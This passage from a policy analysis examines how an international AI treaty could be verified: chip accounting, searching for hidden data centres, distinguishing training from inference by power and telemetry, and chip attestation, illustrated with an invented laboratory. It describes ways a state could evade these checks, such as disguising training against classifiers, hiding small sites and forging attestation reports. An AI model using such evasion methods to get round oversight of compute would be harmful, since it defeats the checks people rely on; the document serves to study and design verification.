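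Kwon and Casper found that the laws leave much to the companies' judgement. A developer must review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The company also sets its own criteria for when a changed model requires a new disclosure. It could assess a model in January, then give it new tools and further training every day in February without any single change seeming large enough to report. The regulator has no independent means of checking the quarterly summary it receives.

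The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts those built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption should not cover agents that help develop commercial models. The exemption's boundary remains untested. Under the accompanying code of practice, companies must reassess the riskiest models when their capabilities change materially, though the companies decide what is material. Companies must submit detailed reports on a model when they put it on the market, so for a purely internal model, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

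Two bills in the US Congress would go further, though both were still proposals when IFP described them in August 2026. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model "when unprompted" shows that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The phrase "when unprompted" could exclude the most common case, since research agents usually start work because someone has told them to.

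Regulators may also lack the power to demand the size of a company's models until they have established that the law covers the company, which they can't do without knowing the size. New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, while California has no register. A treaty could instead cover every site with more than a set number of chips, whatever the company does there. It could require monthly reports, and a notice whenever a laboratory moves more than, say, 2,000 chips from one use to another.

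### A declaration for the invented laboratory

The table gives a possible declaration for April. It assumes that each chip serving customers or running agents produces 100 tokens a second, that a busy chip and its cooling draw 1.2 kilowatts, and that an idle chip draws 0.3.

| Entry | Declared figure | Evidence to compare it with | Reliance on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at three sites | 60,000 + 30,000 + 10,000 | Inspectors' count | Low |
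| Electricity | 83 gigawatt-hours | Meters and utility bills | Low |
| Serving customers | 40,000 chips; 10.4 trillion tokens | Sales records and customers' bills | Medium |
| Large training runs | 25,000 chips; 2.6 × 10^25 operations | Chip speed and running time; the finished model | Medium |
| Experiments | 20,000 chips; 3,000 experiments | Job records | High |
| Internal research agents | 10,000 chips; 20,000 agents; 2.6 trillion tokens | Measured output per chip; usage records | High |
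| Idle | 5,000 chips | Power readings | Medium |
| Research staff | 2,000 people | Payroll and public profiles | Medium |
| Best internal model | Scores on agreed research tests | Repeat of the tests | Medium |
| AI-designed experiments | 2,700, using 12,000 of the experiment chips | Approval records | High |
| Tasks that agents lead | 30%, with a list of tasks people still do | Independent rating of a sample | High |
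| Agents' permissions | Experiments on up to 500 chips without approval | Job records | High |

Some of the checks are simple arithmetic. The chips declared for the five uses must add up to 100,000, as must the chips at the three sites. The agent entries must also agree, which they do if each agent uses 50 tokens a second. If the laboratory declared the same agents on only 5,000 chips, inspectors could run the model on a few chips and check whether it reached 200 tokens a second.

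Suppose the company moves 10,000 chips from customers to research agents and leaves the declaration unchanged. The total stays at 100,000 and the electricity bill hardly changes. But the 30,000 remaining customer chips can produce only 7.8 trillion of the declared 10.4 trillion tokens. At an average price of $10 per million tokens, sales would come to $78 million instead of $104 million, and an auditor should notice the gap. The check is weaker if many customers pay a flat subscription or use the service free. It is also coarse at best, because a 5% error in the customer entry amounts to 2,000 chips, a fifth of those declared for research agents.

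No outside buyer has records that separate training, experiments and agents, because all three happen inside the company. That matters little under a cap on total research computing, but a cap on agents alone would depend on one of the hardest numbers in the table to check. The entries on who designs experiments and which tasks agents lead are even harder to check. They would be useful for warning, where a rough trend is enough, but a state could hardly base an accusation on them.

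Monthly averages can hide large swings in chip use. The laboratory could run 20,000 agent chips for half of April and none for the other half, and still declare 10,000. Daily figures would show this, but also when the laboratory did its work. As a compromise, the laboratory could give inspectors a hash commitment to each day's figures, then reveal the figures only for a few days that the inspectors choose later.

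None of these comparisons would expose an undeclared fourth site if the state also left out its chips, electricity, staff and agents.

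## Checking that no chips or data centres are left out

To find an undeclared fourth site, inspectors need evidence that the state did not supply. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for large, scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

Verifiers can start by looking for chips or for data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on chips, because few companies make them, secret data centres may be hard to detect, and it is becoming easier to train one model across several sites. MIRI points out that monitoring only large sites would push cheaters towards using many small ones.

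### Accounting for every chip

A state's chips should balance like a shop's stock:

missing chips = made at home + imported − exported − destroyed − declared.

Manufacturers and exporters hold most of the records needed for this check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. They think that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre, and that no state could currently run a secret factory for frontier chips.

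Chips sold before the tracking began are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Many of these could probably be traced with further work, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even a known owner may keep chips at an unknown address. Epoch has matched just 15% of the 20.2 million chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large buildings.

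*Introducing Plan A*, a post about a proposed US-China agreement, gives a more hopeful estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. But the remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is still about 300,000, thirty times as many as the invented laboratory uses for its research agents.

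If a rival state has acquired two million chips, an error of 0.5% in the accounts is enough to hide a site of 10,000. Ordinary breakdowns could cause an error of that size. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate the rival would write off 9,000 chips a year, so inspectors should ask to see the dead chips as well as the list.

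Smuggling makes the import figure less certain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' figures implied a total stock of around 100,000 Nvidia H100s in December 2024, but the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Export documents can help trace such chips, though Avellar and Grunewald rate them as weak evidence because people can forge them and many small firms resell chips. A government hiding chips to evade a treaty would also have far more resources than most smugglers.

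### Locating the chips on the list

Once a state has declared its chips, a registry can record the serial number, owner and site of each one. Inspectors can then check a random sample in person. If 1,000 of the invented laboratory's 100,000 registered chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have a roughly 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. If the treaty requires registration, any unregistered chip in a data centre is a breach, whatever it is computing.

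Inspectors need to check more than the labels on servers. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers at an inspection, in place of servers that had already gone to China. A stronger check is to require each chip, while switched on, to authenticate itself with a secret key stored inside it.

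Avellar and Grunewald also propose that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate for inspection. They designed this check for American export controls. A rival great power would be unlikely to agree to send its chips to a US embassy or consulate, though it might accept a neutral office.

Timing a chip's replies to messages is one way to check its location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because networks also add delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how measurements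 from several servers can narrow down the location.

This method is cheap by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

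Delay checks work only while a chip is installed and connected, so they miss chips in transit or storage. They also depend on the chip's key staying secret, and MIRI warns that current chips could not protect it against a well-resourced attacker. A chip that never entered the registry would not be checked, but if the factory's records include its serial number, inspectors can ask the last known owner where it went.

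### Searching for an undeclared site

Suppose the rival state has hidden 10,000 chips in one building. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt for each chip, while Scher and Thiergart use figures that imply about 1.3. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the building draws 14 megawatts. That is slightly more per chip than at the declared sites, because a hidden site may be less efficient.

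Data centres turn almost all of their electricity into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, but such a building needs tall cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on it. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one test, a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

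Electricity records may help find hidden data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. There are few candidates to check at 14 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock, and a cheating state can stop its utilities from handing over records. Analysts can also look for building permits and orders for transformers or chillers, though small sites leave fewer of these traces.

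Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a site of 10,000 chips is mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it. If a state conceals its sites, they think outsiders cannot rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Outsiders should therefore be able to detect the 14-megawatt building if the state doesn't try to hide it, but they may miss it if the state does.

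These estimates are of size and don't show how long a site could stay hidden. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that detection should come before the cheating state gains a meaningful advantage. If intelligence agencies had a 5% chance of finding the site each month, it would have an even chance of staying hidden for about 13 months. At 20% a month, that falls to about three months. Both rates are guesses, and past cases are only a rough guide. The United States, Britain and France exposed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in September 2009, after at least two years of construction but before it had enriched any uranium. A data centre in an existing building could start work much sooner.

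### Research agents do not need one large site

The largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts. The hidden building uses less than 3% as much power as a 500-megawatt site, yet it could double the invented laboratory's agent workforce. A government might therefore correctly rule out a secret site on that scale and still miss a large amount of automated research.

Agents can also work at separate sites, because each can do much of its work alone and send back text and code, whereas chips training a large model must exchange results constantly. Ten sites of 1,000 chips would draw 1.4 megawatts each, well below the level that satellites can reliably detect. But more sites give searchers more chances to find one. Suppose they have an 80% chance of finding the single large site and a 5% chance of finding each small one. If the chances are independent, they have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of finding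 at least one of the ten, half their chance of finding the large site.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that secret training across many sites would need tens of thousands of small installations, each visited by technicians who might report it. Research agents could be harder to catch this way, because they could run at a handful of sites with far fewer staff.

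Under a strict treaty, inspectors would need to find even smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Satellites work reliably only at sites more than 600 times that size, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on chip accounts and informants.

A state benefits sooner from a hidden inference site than from a hidden training site. At the speeds assumed for the invented laboratory, a training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take about 290 days on 10,000 hidden chips and nearly eight years on 1,000. The verifying state has that long to find the site before the model is finished. At an inference site, agents can start useful research on the first day if the state already has a good model to run. Even 1,000 hidden chips would add a tenth to the declared agent workforce.

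Finding a hidden site late also does less good if the site runs agents than if it trains a model. Shutting down a training site halfway through leaves the state with an unfinished model, but a laboratory keeps the ideas and code its agents produced before the shutdown, some of which may have gone into declared training runs. Hidden agents still need experiments, however. By the equation Tadepalli uses, doubling research labour without adding computing power for experiments would speed up progress by about 46%. Close monitoring of the 20,000 declared experiment chips would therefore limit what hidden agents could achieve, unless the state had hidden experiment chips too.

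### Challenging a suspect site

When several signs point to the same building, the verifying state needs a way to inspect it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to demand a challenge inspection, and the host must let inspectors inside the agreed perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which a determined host might remove in that time. The convention guards against removals by letting inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site while they wait. A 14-megawatt power supply and its cooling plant would be much harder to remove or explain away.

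Managed access would be enough to settle the basic question, because inspectors need only establish whether the building contains unregistered AI chips.

A treaty would probably limit the number of challenge inspections to prevent harassment. If it allowed 20 a year and 400 buildings had suitable power and cooling, inspectors choosing at random would have only a 5% chance of visiting any given building each year, so they would need good intelligence to decide where to look. They would also need a government willing to make the accusation, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

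### Monitoring without the rival's consent

IFP argues that US intelligence agencies should monitor foreign computing power without consent, for two reasons. First, equipment that monitors declared data centres cannot reassure a government that fears there is a large undeclared one. Second, rapid progress could push governments or companies into a deal before that equipment is ready, and intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking. IFP proposes using satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and records from the chip supply chain. It compares the task to tracking nuclear material, where American intelligence supports international inspectors.

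The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's promise not to interfere with this kind of collection has many parallels. AMC Insights (2026) found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment in its dataset of treaties, all in bilateral agreements. A US-China treaty could follow those precedents, but a similar clause in an AI treaty with more parties would be new. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence in their six layers of verification because a state can use it without permission. But they consider it unclear how well it works, and other countries may be unable to check what an agency claims to have found.

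The two sides would also start with different advantages. Washington can demand sales records from Nvidia and other American chip companies, which Beijing cannot do. Chinese analysts could read American building permits and company reports, but many chips would still be hard to trace. A treaty might therefore have to give both governments access to the sales records.

Remote collection is much better at finding a site than at showing what it does. Images can reveal a site's location, its stage of construction and the size of its cooling plant, which limits how many chips it can run. Infrared readings can suggest whether the cooling plant is operating. But neither would show the invented laboratory moving 10,000 busy chips from customers to research agents, because the move would hardly change its power use. Even putting all 5,000 idle chips to work would raise the laboratory's total power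 use by only 4.5 megawatts, or about 4%. The agency might learn of such a change from an intercepted message, but only by chance. Regular readings from individual racks require instruments inside the building and the owner's consent.

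## Telling training from inference by power and telemetry

Inspectors with instruments inside a declared data centre can look for physical differences between training and inference. In each training step, the chips run a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and then adjust the parameters (the optimizer update). Inference uses only forward passes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update is especially easy to recognise, because the chip's power draw dips briefly while the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory.

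A large training run repeats these steps in unison on thousands of chips. About once a second, all the chips compute at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published figures in which power falls by about 30% during the exchange. If each of the invented laboratory's 25,000 training chips draws 1 kilowatt, excluding cooling, the site's load would fall by about 7.5 megawatts during each exchange.

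Inference follows demand instead. The chips first process a prompt, which takes a short burst of power, and then generate the answer token by token. A server handles many requests at once and adds new ones as others finish, so the mix of work changes at every step and the power draw has no steady rhythm.

### Nine readings, once a second

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether readings that Nvidia chips already provide are enough to tell training from inference. It uses nine values, recorded once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the host computer. Collecting these readings does not noticeably slow the chip and gives no access to the model's parameters or data.

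The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering or sitting idle. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training. The runs took about 117 chip-hours in total.

The researchers cut the records into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. They then classified each window with a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and vote on the answer. They never tested the forest on windows from runs used to build it.

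The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows (recall) and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of the others as training (a specificity of 96.9%). Accuracy was almost the same with windows of only five seconds.

A treaty might outlast several generations of chips, so the classifier also has to work on hardware that wasn't in its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari left out each of nine GPU models in turn and tested the classifier on the missing one, accuracy was 100% for eight of them and above 99% for the B200. This depended on having training data from a variety of chips, as a classifier trained on data from a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

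Training does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches from memory, but so does some inference, so a simpler rule based on this ratio alone would not have worked. Of 286 set-ups that involved no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore needs the pattern of activity over time as well as its level.

Deliberate disguise by someone who knew how the classifier worked cut detection to 43% in the worst case.

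Even for honest operators, the experiment leaves out some important cases. No run used more than eight chips, and none served many users at once, as the invented laboratory's 40,000 customer chips do. The false-alarm rate on those chips could therefore be higher or lower than 3.1%. The paper's list of ordinary training runs also omits reinforcement learning, which can be mostly inference, so a classifier could easily miss its training steps.

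### Why three alarms in four could be false

About 62% of the runs in the experiment were training, so almost every alarm was correct. Training should be much rarer on chips that a state has declared for inference. Suppose it makes up 1% of 10,000 monitored windows. The classifier flags 99 of the 100 training windows, but it also flags 303 of the 9,900 others. Only 99 of the 402 alarms are real:

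probability of training after an alarm = (0.01 × 0.989) / (0.01 × 0.989 + 0.99 × 0.0306) ≈ 25%.

The classifier would also raise too many false alarms to manage. The hypothetical laboratory has 50,000 chips on inference, and each produces 2,880 half-minute windows a day. Even if the laboratory is entirely honest, the classifier would raise about 4.4 million alarms a day.

Inspectors could set a stricter threshold and accept that they will miss more training. For nine in ten alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.1% to about 0.1%. Inspectors could also wait for a second alarm, which would raise the probability of training from 25% to about 91% if it were independent of the first. But consecutive windows on one chip are far from independent, because a harmless job that resembles training will probably still resemble it a minute later.

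Observing for longer can still help if the test allows for changes in the rhythm of a training run's power use. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a single power meter for a whole facility and searched its readings for the rhythm of a large training run. Their program follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, using a technique borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research. In five-minute recordings, it found at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required at least two meter readings a second; at one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

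They then combined a day's recordings into one verdict, aiming for one false alarm per thousand days. This test still caught 87% of training runs under the most effective disguise they tried. If training took place on 1% of monitored days, about nine in ten alarms would be real. A small model trained under this disguise also needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

These figures come entirely from simulated data, and the researchers have not checked their model of inference against real measurements. The program detects any regular rhythm, so large batches of routine inference might also trigger it. It would probably be less useful for finding experiments, because the simulation had one large job using 90% of the computing power, whereas the invented laboratory might run a hundred small experiments at once, each with its own rhythm.

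### Meters that the host does not control

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chip's readings are genuine. But the host's software collects them and could report false ones, so a treaty would need signed telemetry or separate meters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores another method for cases where inspectors trust neither the chip nor its host computer. It uses delays in computation and memory access as signs of how heavily the chip is in use.

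A separate meter can be simple. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power with a household smart plug during 49 of their workloads and found that the power at the wall broadly followed the chip's own readings. Some of the disguises made the rest of the computer work harder, which showed up only in the plug's readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp used a much faster instrument, a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of workload for five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on. It detected the most difficult disguise only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. When they added a rule to detect the dip during the optimizer update, detection rose to at least 98%.

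Both classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the declared work and flagged anything that looked different. This suits a treaty with detailed declarations, because inspectors do not have to predict how a cheater might disguise forbidden work. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

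Even that rate would mean about 136,000 false alarms a day across 50,000 chips. The estimate is also very uncertain, because the chip was active for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson tested one small model, but a commercial service runs many models under changing demand, and the monitor would need recordings of them all. When he left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every instance of it.

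Incomplete recordings can cause a worse failure. In one test, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have had no reason to suspect a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly run known training to check that the monitor still responds. An alarm is also weaker evidence of training than a positive result from a training classifier, because it shows only that the chip did something undeclared. That could be a harmless calculation that someone forgot to list.

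Inspectors could set only a weak limit on total computation by measuring electricity use instead of classifying workloads, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, so a few energy-intensive operations can draw the same power as many efficient ones. On Nvidia A100 chips, power readings alone could in the worst case leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity as measured in the declared number format.

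That share fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work. At a site of 100,000 chips, that is still the work of 5,900 chips, more than half as many as the laboratory declares for its research agents.

### Both sides will know the detector

Rahman and Tajdari call an evader with full knowledge of the classifier "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to someone infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software. Between rival states, an evader would not need to steal the software. A government is unlikely to let its rival install a sealed device in its most valuable data centres, because the device might leak secrets or produce false accusations. It will want to examine the hardware, the code and the alarm threshold. The verifying state will want the same access to any equipment the host supplies. Other countries will also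 want to know how the detector works before they accept an alarm as evidence of cheating.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose monitoring devices that both sides have vetted. A government that monitors a rival without consent could keep its methods secret, but it would rarely have a sensor attached to the rival's chips.

The 43% figure is therefore a better starting point than the 98.2% for judging a treaty. If training makes up 1% of windows and the false-alarm rate stays the same, only about one alarm in eight would be caused by training, and more than half of the training windows would raise no alarm.

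The problem may be manageable, because the 43% applies to a disguise the classifier had not been trained on. After training on examples, it detected every disguise in the study. The inspected state would also see the updated classifier and could look for new weaknesses. Rahman and Tajdari think this continuing contest favours the defender, but they say more testing is needed to show whether someone with full knowledge of a classifier can always defeat it.

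The other is that disguise slows training, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. At 69%, a three-month run would take almost ten months, which gives inspectors more time to find it. A company racing its competitors might find that delay unacceptable, but a government that wants a secret military model might accept it.

Both sides could publish the detector and its threshold but let inspectors choose chips and times at random, after the laboratory has committed to its records. Because the host couldn't predict the checks, it would have to keep up any disguise and bear its overhead all the time.

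### Can any signal pick out research agents?

Even a perfect detector of training would miss a laboratory moving 10,000 chips from serving customers to running research agents, because both uses are inference. No published experiment appears to have tried to tell these two uses apart by power or telemetry.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of energy use, provides the nearest evidence. The researchers ran a coding agent on 50 software tasks, then a chat service on the same two-GPU server. The GPUs drew about 800 watts while the agent's model generated text and about 150 watts while the agent ran commands or tests. The chat service levelled off at about 800 watts under heavy demand. A lone agent that keeps stopping to use tools should therefore be easy to distinguish from a busy chat service, although the researchers did not build a classifier.

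A laboratory would normally run many agents on each server, so some agents would be working while others paused. Suppose 100 agents share a server and each spends half its time waiting for tools. If they pause independently, between 40 and 60 are active about 96% of the time, and the server is almost never idle. The remaining variation would hardly show up in the power readings. In Luo and colleagues' chat test, raising the output by 29%, from 1,158 to 1,494 tokens a second, increased GPU power by only about 1%.

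Memory use and batch size (the number of requests a server handles together) might also provide clues. *KAIROS* (2026), which describes a system for serving agents, notes that their memory use grows unevenly because they keep long histories. It also evaluates the system by total output, whereas chat services need to reply quickly. A laboratory could likewise run its research agents in larger batches and accept slower replies. But many customers run coding agents too, and some submit large jobs that can wait. These readings might separate agents from chat, or urgent requests from those that can wait, without showing who the users are.

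Time of day is weak evidence for the same reason. Demand from people at work should fall at night, while research agents can run around the clock. Inspectors would therefore have reason to ask why customer chips stayed equally busy all night, but the laboratory could truthfully answer that it has customers in other time zones or sells spare capacity cheaply overnight.

Measuring the volume of data that leaves a large site would reveal little about whether its chips serve customers or research agents, because text takes up very little bandwidth. At 100 tokens a second per chip and about four bytes per token, the 10,000 agent chips together produce 4 megabytes a second, which a good home internet connection could carry. Inspectors would have to trace individual requests to see whether they come from customers outside the company or research agents inside it, and that would require network taps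 or usage records.

If a customer and a researcher send the same prompt to the same model under the same conditions, the chips do the same arithmetic and draw the same power, so faster or more accurate power meters would not help distinguish the two uses.

Physical readings might still help show which model is running. WAVE, a 2026 system that Rahman and Tajdari compare with their own, distinguished between kinds of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, which suggests that different kinds leave different traces. It could not run continuously because it relied on a debugging tool that made the work take 13 to 54 times as long. If a treaty allowed only released models on the customer chips, inspectors could look for signs of any other model. This would expose research agents that used an unreleased model on those chips, but not agents that used the same model as the customers.

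The same readings could help enforce a cap on total research computing. If the laboratory moved chips declared for customer inference to large training runs or experiments, inspectors could use these detectors to look for the change. They would need evidence about the requests themselves to notice if the laboratory used the chips to run research agents instead.

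## Having chips attest to their own work

Inspectors who monitor a chip's power and memory use have to infer what it is computing. Attestation would give them more direct evidence: a cryptographically signed statement that the chip produces about its identity, software or activity. Companies already sell a basic version as part of confidential computing, which uses hardware features to let customers run software on a cloud company's machines without the company being able to read or alter it.

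### From a fused key to a signed report

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) figured out how attestation works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia keeps much of the design secret, so they intercepted messages between the software and the chip and compared what they found with Nvidia's patents.

Nvidia burns a different secret key into fuses inside each chip at the factory, and nobody can change the key afterwards. Nvidia also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

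At startup, the chip checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, before running it. The chip also hashes the firmware and settings to produce what are called measurements. It then combines its fused secret with some of these hashes to make a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key.

To request a report, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, which prevents the laboratory from replaying an old report. The chip returns 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware, and signs them with the attestation key.

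The verifier then checks the certificates, from the chip's own back to Nvidia's root certificate, and uses an Nvidia service to check whether the company has withdrawn any of them. If the certificates and the report's signature are valid, the verifier compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes. If any hash doesn't match, the chip is not in the expected state.

The AI chip's report covers only the chip itself. A second report, from the server's main processor, covers the software image, which is the operating system and programs loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the two work together on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If the image contains the hash of one approved model and blocks any other from loading, the two reports together also show which model the server can run.

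### What a valid report leaves open

Confidential computing protects against a cloud company interfering with the software its customer chose. Under a treaty, the inspected state may control the building, the chips and the software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that the users then become the potential attackers, which most chip security was not built to handle.

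A valid report shows that a genuine chip started with approved firmware and that the server loaded a particular software image. It does not show what the image did over the next month, or what the chip did while the owner had the feature switched off. The H100's report contains no power readings or counts of operations, so those would have to come from the host's software or a separate meter.

Even the facts in the report are less certain when the operator can open the server. Gu and colleagues note that the H100's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe it. Such an attack could easily destroy the chip, but a government could afford to lose many. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 also leaves its memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, while the Blackwell generation encrypts both.

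The server's main processor may be the weaker part. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. In October 2025, university researchers reported an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from Intel servers using physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. The keys also let them fake the protection around Nvidia's GPUs.

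A forged report is dangerous because it passes every check and gives inspectors no reason to look further. Each H100 has its own key, so a cheater who steals one key can forge reports for only that chip. If someone obtained the private key for Nvidia's root certificate, reports from all of Nvidia's chips would be in doubt.

### Proposals that go further

The simplest extension is signed telemetry. A meter inside the chip would count clock cycles or arithmetic operations, and a protected part of the chip would sign the count. In the invented laboratory, each of the 25,000 training chips would sign a count of about 10^21 operations in April, and the counts would add up to the declared 2.6 × 10^25. The signature would not show that the meter had counted correctly.

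Signed records could also help show that no chip time is unaccounted for. The laboratory's 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the signed records, including those for idle time, cover only 99% of those hours, the missing 1% equals 1,000 chips running all month.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes a more ambitious device, a tamper-proof case that would hold an AI chip, or a group of chips, and a smaller "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and monitor all data passing in either direction. If anyone tried to open the case, it would wipe the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

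The guarantee processor would issue a signed receipt for each piece of work, recording what data went in, what computation the chip did and what came out. Other guarantee processors could combine the receipts. For example, three processors might certify how many operations their chips contributed to a model, and a fourth could add these up and report to inspectors only that the total was below the limit.

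Such devices could also enforce rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes limits on how many chips can work together and licences that expire after a set amount of computation. A limit on cluster size would hinder large training runs but do little to stop research agents, which can run on small groups of chips. Licences would give whoever issues them the power to shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state could issue its own licences on a few known chips while the other side only watched.

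These proposals differ widely in how soon they could cover existing chips.

| Mechanism | Maturity | Time to reach installed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | On sale since the H100 | Short where the hardware supports it; older chips need replacing |
| Signed operation counts | Components exist but need testing against a hostile owner | Shorter if a firmware update is enough; several years if chips need new meters |
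| Licences and cluster limits | Proposals | Several years if they need redesigned chips |
| Guarantee processors added to existing servers | Designs published in 2025 | Further research, then a refit of every server |
| Guarantee processors built into new chips | Designs published in 2025 | Several years of development, then the time it takes to replace older chips |

Confidential computing is spreading, although *Confidential LLM Inference* found in September 2025 that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered it on H100s in regular service. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, running safety tests on a model while keeping both the tests and the model private.

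Building new features into chips takes much longer. If a redesign took three years and the last unprotected chips then ran for another three, inspectors would have to deal with unprotected chips for about six years. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) therefore also consider adding hardware to existing chips or changing only their firmware or software. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras instead of a tamper-proof case.

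### Three reports from one laboratory

Suppose all of the invented laboratory's chips could issue reliable receipts. April's report on the large training run would contain the number of operations and hashes of the training code, the data, and the model at the start and end of the month. Inspectors could follow the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began and add up the computation along the way.

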